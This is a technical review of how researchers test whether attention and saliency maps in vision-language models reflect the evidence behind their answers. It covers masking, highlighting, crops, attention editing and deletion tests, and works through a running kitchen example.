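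Averaging over heads can make attention appear to depart from the formula even when every head follows it. Suppose another head puts 0.05 of its attention on the table, 0.30 on the window, 0.65 on the text and none on the cup. Removing the cup leaves that head unchanged. In the average of the two heads, the table rises from 0.125 to 0.19, a gain of 53%, and the window from 0.20 to 0.23, a gain of 17%, so the model seems to favour the table. To avoid this mistake, the program has to predict each head's attention separately and then average the predictions.

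Masking can also change the words of the answer. If the model writes "The cup is red" for the original picture and "There is no cup" for the masked one, the two maps come from different reading tokens. Feeding the original answer back to the model with the masked picture keeps the words the same, but the model may then be processing a sentence it would not have written for that picture.

### Measured shifts

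Few researchers have published direct before-and-after measurements of attention in VLMs that write text. The existing measurements are small or involve something other than hiding an object.

In one example, *VisiPruner* (2025) removes the attention sinks among the image tokens. These sinks had held 0.053 of the attention. The sinks in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's question) gained 0.051, so almost all of the freed attention went to tokens unrelated to the picture. The proportional rule predicts this if the system prompt sinks already held about 90% of the attention, which is possible for a strong sink. If they held much less, their scores must have risen relative to those of other tokens.

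*The Cost of Language* (2026) hides text instead of part of the image. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a question about four candidate images, then replaced all the text after the images. In layer 22, averaged over heads, the answer position's attention to the images roughly tripled, from 3.63% to 11.09%, but the model gave the same wrong answer. The result covers only one question and one layer. Replacing the text also affects the answer position's query, so we can't tell how much of the rise occurs only because attention weights must sum to one.

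Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the only numerical test of the proportional rule on ordinary parts of a picture, in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. When they made small pixel changes within the regions that had the most attention, other regions' gains in attention roughly followed the rule (r = 0.409). Changes to random regions produced no clear pattern. The correlation means that the rule accounts for about 17% of the variation, even though the changes were much gentler than painting over an object.

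None of these experiments masked a meaningful object and then compared the whole attention map with both the proportional prediction and an equal-sized control. So there is still little direct evidence on whether VLMs shift attention to other parts of an image when an object is masked.

### How the mask itself changes the result

The r = 0.5 case in the kitchen example, where the paint draws more attention than the cup did, is plausible. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) covered parts of car photographs with flat grey or with cut-outs of vegetation, smoke and rubble. They used an image classifier that names the type of car, so the results may not carry over to VLMs. The classifier's saliency stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car when the masks were grey, but often moved to the covering material when it was vegetation or rubble. These results come from a few example saliency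 maps made with a gradient-based method, and they did not measure the size of the effect. They did measure accuracy, which fell more with vegetation and rubble than with grey masks of the same shape.

A mask that covers exactly an object's pixels can still reveal the object by its outline. A masked cup, for example, becomes a grey shape with a handle. PixelSHAP scores objects by hiding them, and Goldshmidt compared three mask shapes for it: the exact outline, a rectangular box around the object, and a box with gaps that leave neighbouring objects visible. The table gives the percentage of questions for which PixelSHAP ranked first the object that GPT-4o had judged to be the right one.

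| Model | Exact outline | Box | Box that spares neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

The plain box changed the answers most in all four models but was the worst at finding the right object in three of them, so a large effect on the answer is a poor reason to choose a mask. Goldshmidt's explanation is that the box also hides parts of other objects, whose effects are then counted towards the wrong object. Goldshmidt attributes the weaker results for exact outlines to the silhouettes they leave. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately, and for LLaVA-1.5-7B the difference between the exact outline and the best box is within the margin of error.

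The fill used to mask a region also affects the saliency map. Xing and colleagues optimised their maps by replacing pixels with a blurred copy of the picture, a blank image or random noise. They wanted a fill with as little visual information as possible that still resembled a natural image. They compared the maps by insertion score, which is higher when restoring the top-ranked regions quickly brings back the answer. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, blur scored 0.811, noise 0.696 and blank 0.644, and blur also scored highest on the other two benchmarks. In the deletion test, which removes the top-ranked regions instead, the differences were much smaller, and noise did slightly better than blur on CV-Bench.

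The right fill also depends on the question. Blurring a red cup hides its shape and any writing on it but leaves a reddish smear, so a model could still answer "red" when asked "What colour is the cup?". A light blur would then make the cup seem unimportant, even if the answer depended on it entirely. Painting the cup grey removes the colour but adds a sharp edge.

### Masked pictures are unlike the training data

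A more general objection to every fill is that masked images differ from the photographs models learn from, which rarely contain grey rectangles. If the answer or the attention changes after masking, the model may have lost the evidence, or it may just handle such pictures badly. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection to tests on image classifiers in 2019. To address it, they removed the same regions from the training images and retrained the classifier, so that its training data included such gaps.

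Gijzen and colleagues similarly fine-tune their classifier on pictures with grey masks. They found that each version did best on pictures with about as much hidden as the largest masks it was trained on, so they keep several versions and choose one based on how much of the picture is covered. This works well for recognising cars behind bushes, but it has a drawback for explaining a model, because the retrained model may rely on different evidence from the original. Retraining a large VLM for every set of masks would also take a lot of compute.

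A simpler approach is to mask less of the image. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026), which uses masked images to train VLMs to rely on visual input, warns that overly destructive masks can cause failures of this kind. Its method blacks out the patches that most affect how strongly a response depends on the image and leaves the rest readable.

Researchers can also replace an object with realistic background. *What Do They See?* (2026) uses an image generator to remove one object at a time from driving scenes. These pictures should be closer to the training data than ones with grey fills or blur, so a change in the output is more likely to be due to the missing object.

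However, the result may depend on what the generator puts in the removed object's place. If it replaces a cup with a saucer, the edit adds an object as well as removing one. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which covers the same object-removal study as Wen and colleagues' paper, checks for this by regenerating all the altered scenes with a very different generator. The gap between people and models remained statistically significant, so it is unlikely to come from the quirks of one generator, though the two generators could share some.

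Edits can also leave clues to the removed object. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) discarded scenes in which something still identified the object, such as one where the red glare of a vehicle's taillights remained after the vehicle was removed. The equivalent in the kitchen would be the cup's shadow on the table or its reflection in the window.

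Blocking attention avoids unnatural images, but Kang and colleagues point out that forcing attention weights to zero also puts a model in a state that didn't occur in training. Liu and colleagues try to reduce this problem by using average vectors, whose values are typical of image tokens.

All of these remedies still need a control. Kadir and Sonntag use one in a test with four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, where one cell holds the right answer. They block a set of heads from the cell with the answer, and then from a cell with a wrong option. If the probability of the right letter is 0.45 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, the score is the difference, 0.35. The two cells are the same size, so any general harm from blocking a quarter of the picture should cancel out.

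### Why the object may survive its tokens

If an image shows a cup on a table, deleting the tokens that cover the cup may not remove all the information about the cup, because the encoder may already have mixed some of it into the tokens that cover the table.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found that background tokens can also carry information about the spatial order of objects. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of three coloured squares in a row and asked questions such as what colour the square to the left of the green one was. They also trained a simple classifier to tell from a square's tokens whether it was on the left, in the middle or on the right, and it was almost always correct. When they applied the classifier to the empty background, its predictions formed vertical strips in line with the squares,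 so the tokens for blank areas above and below the left-hand square also encoded "left".

To test whether the model used this information, the team swapped tokens between two pictures:

1. The original picture has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, with green in the middle. The correct answer is "red".
2. A second picture has the red and blue squares the other way round.
3. The program takes the red square's tokens from the right of the second picture and puts them on the left of the original. It moves the blue square's tokens to the right in the same way.
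4. The colours are now in the same places as before, but the red tokens come from a square that stood on the right.

If the model relied on order information in the squares' own tokens, swapping only those tokens should change its answer to "blue", but it did not reliably do so. The answer switched to "blue" when the team swapped the background strips along with the squares. Each square covered 2 × 2 tokens on a 12 × 12 grid, and the strips were four tokens wide, so the swap that worked involved many more tokens. The team found similar behaviour in five models from three families.

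In another experiment, Cui and colleagues removed the order information from both the squares and the background. Accuracy fell a lot but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing, because the language model's middle layers reconstructed the order. So even a thorough mask at the input may leave enough information for later layers to reconstruct what it hid.

Liu and colleagues reached a related result with photographs of household objects. They replaced one object's tokens with the average vector and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw a box around that object and, in a separate task, to choose its position relative to another object.

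| Tokens replaced | Correct boxes | Correct relations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| The object | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| The object and a margin of one token | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| Random tokens, as many as the object | 84.4% | 95.4% |
| Random tokens, as many as object and margin | 83.3% | 94.5% |

The model could no longer outline the object but could still tell, for example, that it was to the left of the other one. Accuracy on relations fell noticeably only when the mask extended to the surrounding tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on relations was 24.8% before any masking, which is no better than guessing among four options, so masking seemed to affect it even less.

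The high accuracy on relations may also come from the shape of the mask. A cluster of identical average vectors forms a silhouette, from which the model might infer that something used to be there. Random replacements are scattered and wouldn't give this clue. Silhouettes don't easily explain why accuracy fell when the mask grew by one token, because the larger cluster marked the same place. Still, a fairer control would replace a cluster of the same shape elsewhere in the picture.

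An object's own tokens seem to matter much more for questions about what the object is. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that replacing an object's tokens hurt a model's ability to identify it more than replacing a similar number of tokens chosen at random or by gradients. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds in three models that both naming an object and drawing a box around it depend on tokens within its boundaries. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose model also lost the ability to draw boxes. The swap experiments concern spatial order, so they don't show that a cup's colour or identity spreads across the background in the same way.

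Masking earlier can prevent this kind of leak. *Cloak* (2026), which hides a robot's gripper from the model that controls it, blocks attention to the masked patches in every layer of the encoder and in the later layers, so no information from them reaches other tokens. *Cloak* masks a patch only if the mask covers more than half of its pixels, so thin edges of an object can remain visible. Liu and colleagues instead replace every token that overlaps the object by even one pixel, which covers the edges but also removes some of the surrounding background.

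## What happens when a region is highlighted?

Highlighting keeps a region in the image and makes it stand out. Researchers mostly do this to get better answers, so they measure accuracy more often than changes in the model's attention. Each of the five main ways to highlight a region changes something different.

| Highlight | What enters the model | Why attention might move |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn mark (circle, box, arrow, number) | As many image tokens as before, with new content where the mark lies | The mark stands out, and marks in training pictures may have come with text about the marked object |
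| Dimmed or blurred surroundings | The region's original pixels, with less detail elsewhere | Tokens for the surroundings may get lower scores |
| Heat map laid over the image | Pixels dimmed by different amounts, depending on the map | As with dimming, but by degrees |
| Added crop | The original image tokens plus a second set for the region | More tokens cover the region, in finer detail |
| Edited attention | The original pixels and tokens | The program changes the weights itself |

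As with masking, the softmax can raise attention to a region even if the region's own scores don't change. In the kitchen example, if dimming halves the exponentiated scores of the table, the window and the wall, the total falls from 1 to 0.825. The cup's weight then rises from 0.40 to 0.48, and the text's from 0.25 to 0.30.

A crop can have a much larger effect. Suppose the cup fills a single image token with a weight of 0.02, and a crop adds 100 more cup tokens with the same score. Before renormalizing, the total weight rises from 1 to 3, so the cup's share rises from 0.02 to 2.02/3, or about 0.67.

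### Drawn marks

An early test of drawn marks used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption but writes no text. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023) describes drawing a red circle around one point at a time on photographs of birds and having CLIP match the marked pictures to the names of body parts. CLIP found the right place for 46.5% of the names, compared with 15.8% when the researchers cropped the picture around each point and 8.2% for random guessing. The researchers suggest that circles work better because they preserve the context that a tight crop removes.

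Circles had a larger advantage for people than for other objects. When CLIP had to find the person that a phrase described, it was right 58.6% of the time with circles, compared with 43.5% with an earlier method based on crops. For other objects, it was right 39.9% of the time with circles and 39.0% with the earlier method.

Averaged over colours and sizes, circles scored 33.5%, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. Red circles did slightly better than purple ones, even though purple is rarer in photographs, so standing out from the background doesn't fully explain why circles work. Shtedritski and colleagues think CLIP learned the convention from pictures people had annotated. They searched 6 million pictures from a dataset that overlaps with CLIP's training data, checked the 10,000 most likely candidates by hand, and found 70 with marks drawn on them.

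A convention learned this way can bring other associations with it. Shtedritski and colleagues had CLIP sort 1,352 cropped pictures of people into positive, neutral and criminal categories. Adding a red circle raised the share that one version of CLIP labelled as criminal from 29.8% to 47.9%, and lowered the share with a positive label, such as "honest person", from 22.7% to 1.6%. The researchers suspect that the training data included police footage and missing-person reports with circled faces. The circle marked the right person and hid almost nothing, but it still changed the output because it added meaning to the picture.

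*Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) labels many regions at once with marks such as numbers, so that a user can ask about "object 3" and the model can reply with a number. According to the paper, earlier kinds of mark were hard for a language model to put into words. Any improvement from numbered marks may therefore come from regions being easier to refer to, without any extra attention to the right object.

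Marks can also move attention inside a vision encoder. *Learning Visual Prompts for Guiding the Attention of Vision Transformers* (2024) uses 20,000 ImageNet pictures to optimise a mark that draws attention to wherever it is placed, then compares attention maps with and without it. Each of the five encoders tested needed a different pattern, so a red circle may move attention in one VLM and do little in another. The maps come from the encoder, so they don't show how the language model's attention to the image tokens changes.

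### Dimming the rest of the picture

*Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced a highlight that depends on the question. A second model, such as CLIP, makes a heat map for the question, and the method multiplies the picture's pixels by that map. *The Role of Background Information in Reducing Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies this automatically to more than 20,000 objects, using either CLIP or LLaVA to make the map. LLaVA's map averages attention over heads and answer tokens, so any attention sink on it would brighten an irrelevant patch in the highlighted picture.

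Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, clean the map before using it. They start from the observation that deep layers often attend to the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. On about 100 questions for which people have marked the evidence, find the 10% of layers whose attention best separates the evidence from the rest of the picture.
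2. For a new question, average the attention maps from those layers.
3. If a patch scores more than ten times as high as every neighbour, replace its score with the neighbours' average. Then blur the map with a kernel half as wide as the picture's shorter side.
4. Darken the picture according to the map and ask the question about the darkened picture.

For a pixel with map score e, the last step is

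new pixel = (α + (1 − α)e) × old pixel

With α = 0.5, a pixel with a brightness of 200 stays at 200 where e = 1 and falls to 100 where e = 0. The wide blur makes the highlight more like a soft spotlight than an outline. Removing the blur lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, more than removing any other single part of the method. Very strong dimming also lowered accuracy because it removed too much context.

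The team tested eight VLMs on four sets of questions about documents and text in photographs. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | Source of the map | Original picture | Highlighted picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Qwen2.5-VL | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Itself | 73.4 | 78.4 |
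| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Itself | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Itself | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.3 | 82.9 |

The average gain was 5.67 points. However, four of the models used maps from Qwen2.5-VL because reading their own attention caused memory problems. One of these, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, had the largest gain, 11.1 points. Because its map came from a much more accurate model, that gain doesn't show that LLaVA-NeXT had already found the evidence. The four models that used their own maps gained 5.5 points on average, which better supports the team's claim that VLMs locate evidence they then fail to use.

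Telling the models to attend to the visual evidence raised accuracy by only about 0.1 points on average, so a general reminder doesn't explain the gain from highlighting. But having the model write down detailed information from the unchanged image before answering raised accuracy by about 3.6 points, so some of the errors could be fixed without highlighting.

The main experiments also don't test highlighting the wrong region. Dimming most of a cluttered document might help a little wherever the bright area is, or it might hurt unless the bright area covers the answer. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 5.67 points depends on where the highlight is placed.

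### Adding a crop

Cropping can give the model detail it didn't have before. LLaVA-1.5 resizes its input to 336 × 336 pixels and turns it into 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. A word that takes up 0.5% of the picture covers about three tokens. After cropping and enlarging, the same word can cover more than a hundred.

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They cropped the smallest square containing the known location of the answer, enlarged it, and gave it to the model with the original picture.

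| Share of the picture taken up by the answer | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 with crop | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 39.4% | 70.0% | 65.8% | 75.6% |
| 0.5% to 5% | 47.7% | 65.4% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| 5% or more | 50.7% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

Small answers gained the most, as we'd expect if the models lacked resolution. But small words are also harder to find, and a crop around the correct answer reveals its location. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) raises the same problem for crops chosen by a separate model, since a gain could come from knowing where to look or from seeing more detail. Its solution is to choose the crop using the VLM's own attention or gradients, so the location comes from the VLM itself.

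Zhang and colleagues extended this idea by making one attention map for the question and another for the instruction "Write a general description of the image", then dividing the first by the second to get relative attention. This removes much of the effect of attention sinks. If a patch of wall has a weight of 0.30 on both maps, its relative attention is 1. If the cup has 0.10 for the question and 0.02 for the description, its relative attention is 5. The program then slides windows of several sizes over the resulting map, picks one with high relative attention, and adds an enlarged crop of that window to the input.

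With this method, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.8% to 55.2%. Crops chosen with an object detector, a segmentation model or CLIP raised it to at most 49.4%. Averaging the map over all layers gave 55.5%, so the result did not depend on finding one good layer. This is reasonable evidence that LLaVA-1.5 often located the text but lacked enough detail to read it.

On V*, a benchmark of very large images, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.3% when the program cut each image into blocks and made a separate map for each block. With a single map of the shrunken image, accuracy was 47.6%. About 15 of the 20 percentage points gained therefore depended on giving the model more detail during the search, and don't show that it could find the object in its original input.

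Zhang and colleagues found that the method helped little with questions about counting or relations between objects, because it adds only one crop. A close-up of one cup, for example, doesn't help much with "Do these two cups match?". On GQA, a benchmark with mostly large objects, accuracy rose only from 60.5% to 61.0%.

*LookWise* (2026) reports that unnecessary crops can also mislead the model by adding redundant or noisy detail to simple pictures. It treats a picture as needing a crop only if cropping raises the model's confidence. This test is imperfect because a crop can also raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

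*AnswerMap* tested Qwen3-VL-4B on 500 TextVQA questions, of which the model answered 458 correctly from the picture alone. *AnswerMap* then added either a crop of the region with the highest map scores or, as a control, a random crop. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | | | 91.6% |
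| Crop from the map | 21 of 42 | 17 of 458 | 92.4% |
| Random crop | 16 of 42 | 29 of 458 | 89.0% |

According to the paper, the map's crop "fixes half of the model's wrong answers", but a random crop fixed 38% of them. Some random crops may have included the answer by luck, and adding any second image may be enough to change an uncertain answer. The difference is clearer among answers that were right to begin with, where random crops made 29 wrong and the map's crops made 17 wrong. Overall, the map's crop fixed 21 answers and spoiled 17, a net gain of only four that could easily be due to chance.

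### What a repaired answer shows about the original one

Suppose a VLM says that a small red cup is white, then answers "red" after someone adds a crop of the cup. The original answer may have come from a language prior, from glare on the cup, or from a white plate next to it. The crop could fix the mistake in all three cases, so the new answer doesn't show which was the cause. To find out, we have to test the original picture. If the model still says "white" when we paint over the cup but not when we paint over the plate, the plate is the likely source.

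The new answer shows that the model can answer correctly when given the region in this form, along with whatever else the highlight adds. A crop adds resolution, while a circle adds content to the image and acts as an instruction to talk about whatever is inside it. In both cases, the model does better with an input it didn't have when it gave the original answer.

To test whether a crop helps by adding detail or by pointing to a location, researchers could shrink the region to the resolution the model already had, then enlarge it again. This crop would have the same size and position but no new detail. For a drawn mark, they could put the same circle around another object. If a circle around the window also changes the answer from "white" to "red", the circle's location probably isn't what helped.

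### Raising attention inside the model

Editing the attention weights avoids adding detail or visible marks. Kang and colleagues do this in Visual Attention Redistribution, which moves weight from attention sinks to other image tokens. It edits only the heads that they had identified as focusing on the image. In those heads, it takes a share p of the weight on every sink, including sinks in the text, which gives a budget

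Ω = p × (total weight on sinks)

It then divides the budget among the image tokens that are not sinks, in proportion to their existing weights:

new a_i = a_i + Ω × a_i / (total weight on those image tokens)

The team sets p to 0.6. For example, a head might place 0.30 of its attention on the start-of-text marker, 0.10 on an attention sink in the wall area of the image, 0.20 on the cup, 0.10 on the table and 0.30 on the question. The budget is 0.6 × (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.24. The cup gets two thirds of this and rises to 0.36, while the table gets the rest and rises to 0.18.

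The cup still has twice the weight of the table, because the method amplifies whatever each head already attended to in the image and doesn't choose a region. If a head had attended mostly to the wrong object, the edit would amplify that attention too.

The method raised scores on every reported benchmark for all six models, although many gains were under one point. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, which contains questions from blind people about their own photographs. The edit had to be limited to the right heads. When the team applied it to every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable responses and scored zero on all three benchmarks in that test.

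Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, take attention from the system tokens instead. These are the tokens before the image, including the opening marker and the standing instructions. Earlier studies found that they often hold more than 70% of the attention. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, the team moves all of this attention to the image and the question, in proportion to what each already has. If the system tokens hold 0.70, the image 0.10 and the question 0.20, the image rises to 0.33 and the question to 0.67.

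The aim is to stop the model from answering "yes" regardless of the picture. The table shows results from four tests. HallusionBench includes optical illusions, Winoground uses captions with the same words in a different order, and POPE consists of questions about whether an object is in the picture. MME is broader and includes recognising landmarks and artworks.

| Benchmark | Correct share of "yes" | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
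|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 45.6% | 53.3% |
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% | 75.4% | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| POPE, absent objects that suit the scene | 50.0% | 57.9% | 45.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| POPE, random absent objects | 50.0% | 49.7% | 42.0% | 90.4% | 88.7% |
| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% | 29.0% | 79.0% | 72.8% |

Removing the system weight without giving it to other tokens had almost no effect on HallusionBench, where the model still answered "yes" 89.3% of the time. This fits the evidence that sinks contribute little themselves. The improvement came from amplifying the image and the question.

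Chan and colleagues conclude that the edit makes the model rely on finer details, which helps with subtle differences but hurts when a general impression is enough. Their evidence is that image and text representations became less similar after the edit. A simpler possible explanation is that the edit mainly makes "no" more likely. That would help where the model says "yes" too often and hurt where it doesn't, which matches the results in the table. A useful comparison would be to add a fixed bonus to the score of "no" without changing the attention.

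The gains also don't show that the model needed to attend more to the image. Moving all the system weight to the image gave 51.5% accuracy on HallusionBench, while moving it all to the question gave 58.0%. Doubling the attention to the image gave 45.9%, barely above the original 45.6%.

Kang and colleagues found the opposite in the same model. Accuracy on POPE fell from 84.8% to 70.0% when they moved weight to text and rose to 85.9% when they moved it to the image. They edited selected heads throughout most of the network, whereas Chan and colleagues edited only the last quarter. By those late layers, the question tokens may already contain information from the image, so giving them more weight could also strengthen the visual evidence.

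## Does the answer depend on the region the map marks?

Researchers first debated this question with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied classifiers that use attention to weight the words of a passage. For many passages, they could replace the attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same verdict. If a classifier calls a film review negative whether most of the weight is on "dull" or on "the", a heat map that highlights "dull" doesn't explain the verdict. The verdict may stay the same because each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours, so moving weight from "dull" to "the" need not lose the content of "dull".

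Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had found the replacement weights separately for each passage, with the rest of the model fixed, instead of training a model to produce them. On some datasets, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as using the learned weights. Attention added little to performance on those datasets, so they couldn't show whether it explains a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights doesn't prove the first one wrong.

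Researchers can hide the cup in the kitchen photograph and test directly whether the model still writes "red". For someone looking at a heat map of the photograph, that matters more than whether other weights would also have led to "red".

Some maps fail a more basic check, which is whether they change when the model's learned weights are randomized. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals, gave much the same maps as before. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, and people may find them convincing because they trace the outlines of objects.

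Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because randomising a VLM's weights would change its attention map even if the original map had marked only attention sinks.

### Deletion and insertion scores

The deletion test removes regions in the order in which the map ranks them and records the probability f of the original answer at each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve:

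deletion score = ∫₀¹ f(image without its top-ranked share k) dk

A low score means the answer became unlikely early. The insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the regions in the same order. Its score is also the area under the curve, but here a high score is better.

Suppose a model answers "red" with a probability of 0.9, and blurring the whole image lowers that probability to 0.1. The table shows the probability after removing or restoring each quarter of the image.

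| Test | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map's order | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, map's order | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |

Deletion mainly measures whether the marked region is necessary for the answer, and insertion mainly measures whether it is sufficient. Removing enough of any picture will change the answer, so the random order serves as a control, and a map has to do better than a random choice of the same area.

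Raw scores from different models aren't comparable, because one model may give the original image 0.9 and another may give it 0.5. Xing and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that the original image gets 1 and the blurred image gets 0. In the example, this turns 0.275 into (0.275 − 0.1) / 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

### How often does hiding the region change the answer?

*AnswerMap* uses a simpler version of the deletion test to compare several kinds of map. It reduces each map to an 8 × 8 grid, paints the eight highest-scoring cells (12.5% of the picture) grey, and asks the question again. It then measures the percentage of correct answers that change. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on TextVQA and on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations.

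| Map | TextVQA | GQA | GQA without yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | 36.8 | 17.1 | 15.3 |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Attention, "best" layer | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Random region | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
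| Random region outside every map's region | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

On GQA, painting over the region that attention marks changed no more answers than painting over a random region. On TextVQA, it changed more than twice as many, so the paper's statement that attention "fails both" of its tests is too strong for that dataset. Rollout was close to random on both datasets. Blurring the region instead of painting it grey hardly changed the TextVQA results.

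Redundant evidence can't account for all of attention's low score. Hiding AnswerMap's region, which was the same size, changed 53.4% of the answers to the same questions. So for at least 53.4 − 18.8 = 34.6% of the answers, hiding eight cells could change the answer, but hiding the eight with the highest attention did not.

AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less secure. It was 4.6 points on the 4-billion-parameter model but less than one point on each of the other three models. On those three, AnswerMap's main advantage is speed.

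The lower rates on GQA partly reflect questions that didn't need the image, which *AnswerMap* identifies by removing the whole image. On TextVQA, hiding the map's region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image and 22.0% of those that didn't. On GQA without the yes/no questions, the figures were 30.0% and 18.7%. These figures and the overall rates imply that about 89% of the TextVQA answers needed the image, compared with about 66% on GQA.

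Deletion was also more likely to change the answer when the map's peak was higher. When *AnswerMap* sorted the TextVQA questions by their highest score, deletion changed 44.3% of the answers in the lowest third and 64.2% in the highest. Even in the highest group, 35.8% of the answers did not change.

A further experiment covers cases where the model answers "yes" when asked whether an object is in a picture. If the object was there, hiding the region the map marked changed the answer 41.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a random region. If the object was absent, the figures were 69.5% and 11.2%. The false answers were therefore sensitive to something in the image, perhaps an object that resembled the missing one, but they also changed more often when a random region was hidden. Each kind of answer needs its own random-region control, because an unstable answer can make any map look faithful.

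### Agreement with the model's own pointing

The second test in *AnswerMap* compares a map with the place the model points to. The program prompts the model to locate something, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and return the coordinates of its centre. It then measures how high the map is at that point in two ways. NSS is the map's score at the point, in standard deviations above the map's mean. AUC is the probability that the cell containing the point scores higher than a randomly chosen cell, so 0.5 is chance. The last column below gives a third measure, the correlation between the coordinates of the point and those of the map's centre of mass.

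| Map | NSS | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 grid | 1.36 | 0.824 | 0.665 |
| AnswerMap, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids combined | 1.56 | 0.853 | 0.711 |
| Occlusion | 1.04 | 0.649 | 0.504 |
| Token Activation Map | 0.77 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.33 | 0.656 | 0.706 |
| Attention, "best" layer | −0.22 | 0.380 | 0.224 |
| Attention, last layer | −0.15 | 0.464 | −0.036 |
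| Random map | −0.05 | 0.486 | 0.048 |

These results are from 800 object descriptions in RefCOCOg, a dataset of photographs with descriptions of the objects in them. Two controls confirm that AnswerMap's maps follow the picture. A blank picture gave an AUC of exactly 0.5, and a picture swapped in from another example gave 0.475.

The ranking depends on the measure. Relevance propagation trails far behind AnswerMap on NSS but matches it on correlation. Layer 15 of 36, labelled the "best" for attention, beat the last layer only on correlation and did worse on both NSS and AUC. So attention can do better than the AUC of 0.380, even in this model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attention reached 0.634 and was the strongest of the rival methods. *AnswerMap* attributes the poor result on the smaller model to attention sinks, since the centre of the attention map hardly moved from one description to the next.

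Checking whether a saliency map agrees with where the model points doesn't test what caused the answer, because the point is a separate output given in reply to a different prompt. In the white-cup example, the map and the point could agree perfectly on where the cup is, even though the answer came from a language prior.

The test also favours AnswerMap because it works by asking the model whether the thing described is in each band, which is close to asking where it is. An attention map records how the model reads its input, and it need not peak at the centre of an object. For example, a model could identify a truck by the number on its door and still point to the middle of the truck.

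### Attention maps that passed a deletion test

Other experiments support attention maps. Hutchinson and colleagues applied a deletion metric to their maps of charts and concluded that the maps are causally faithful. But most of a chart is often blank, so a map that marked any lines and labels could score better than a random region. A fairer control would remove the same amount of ink from another part of the chart.

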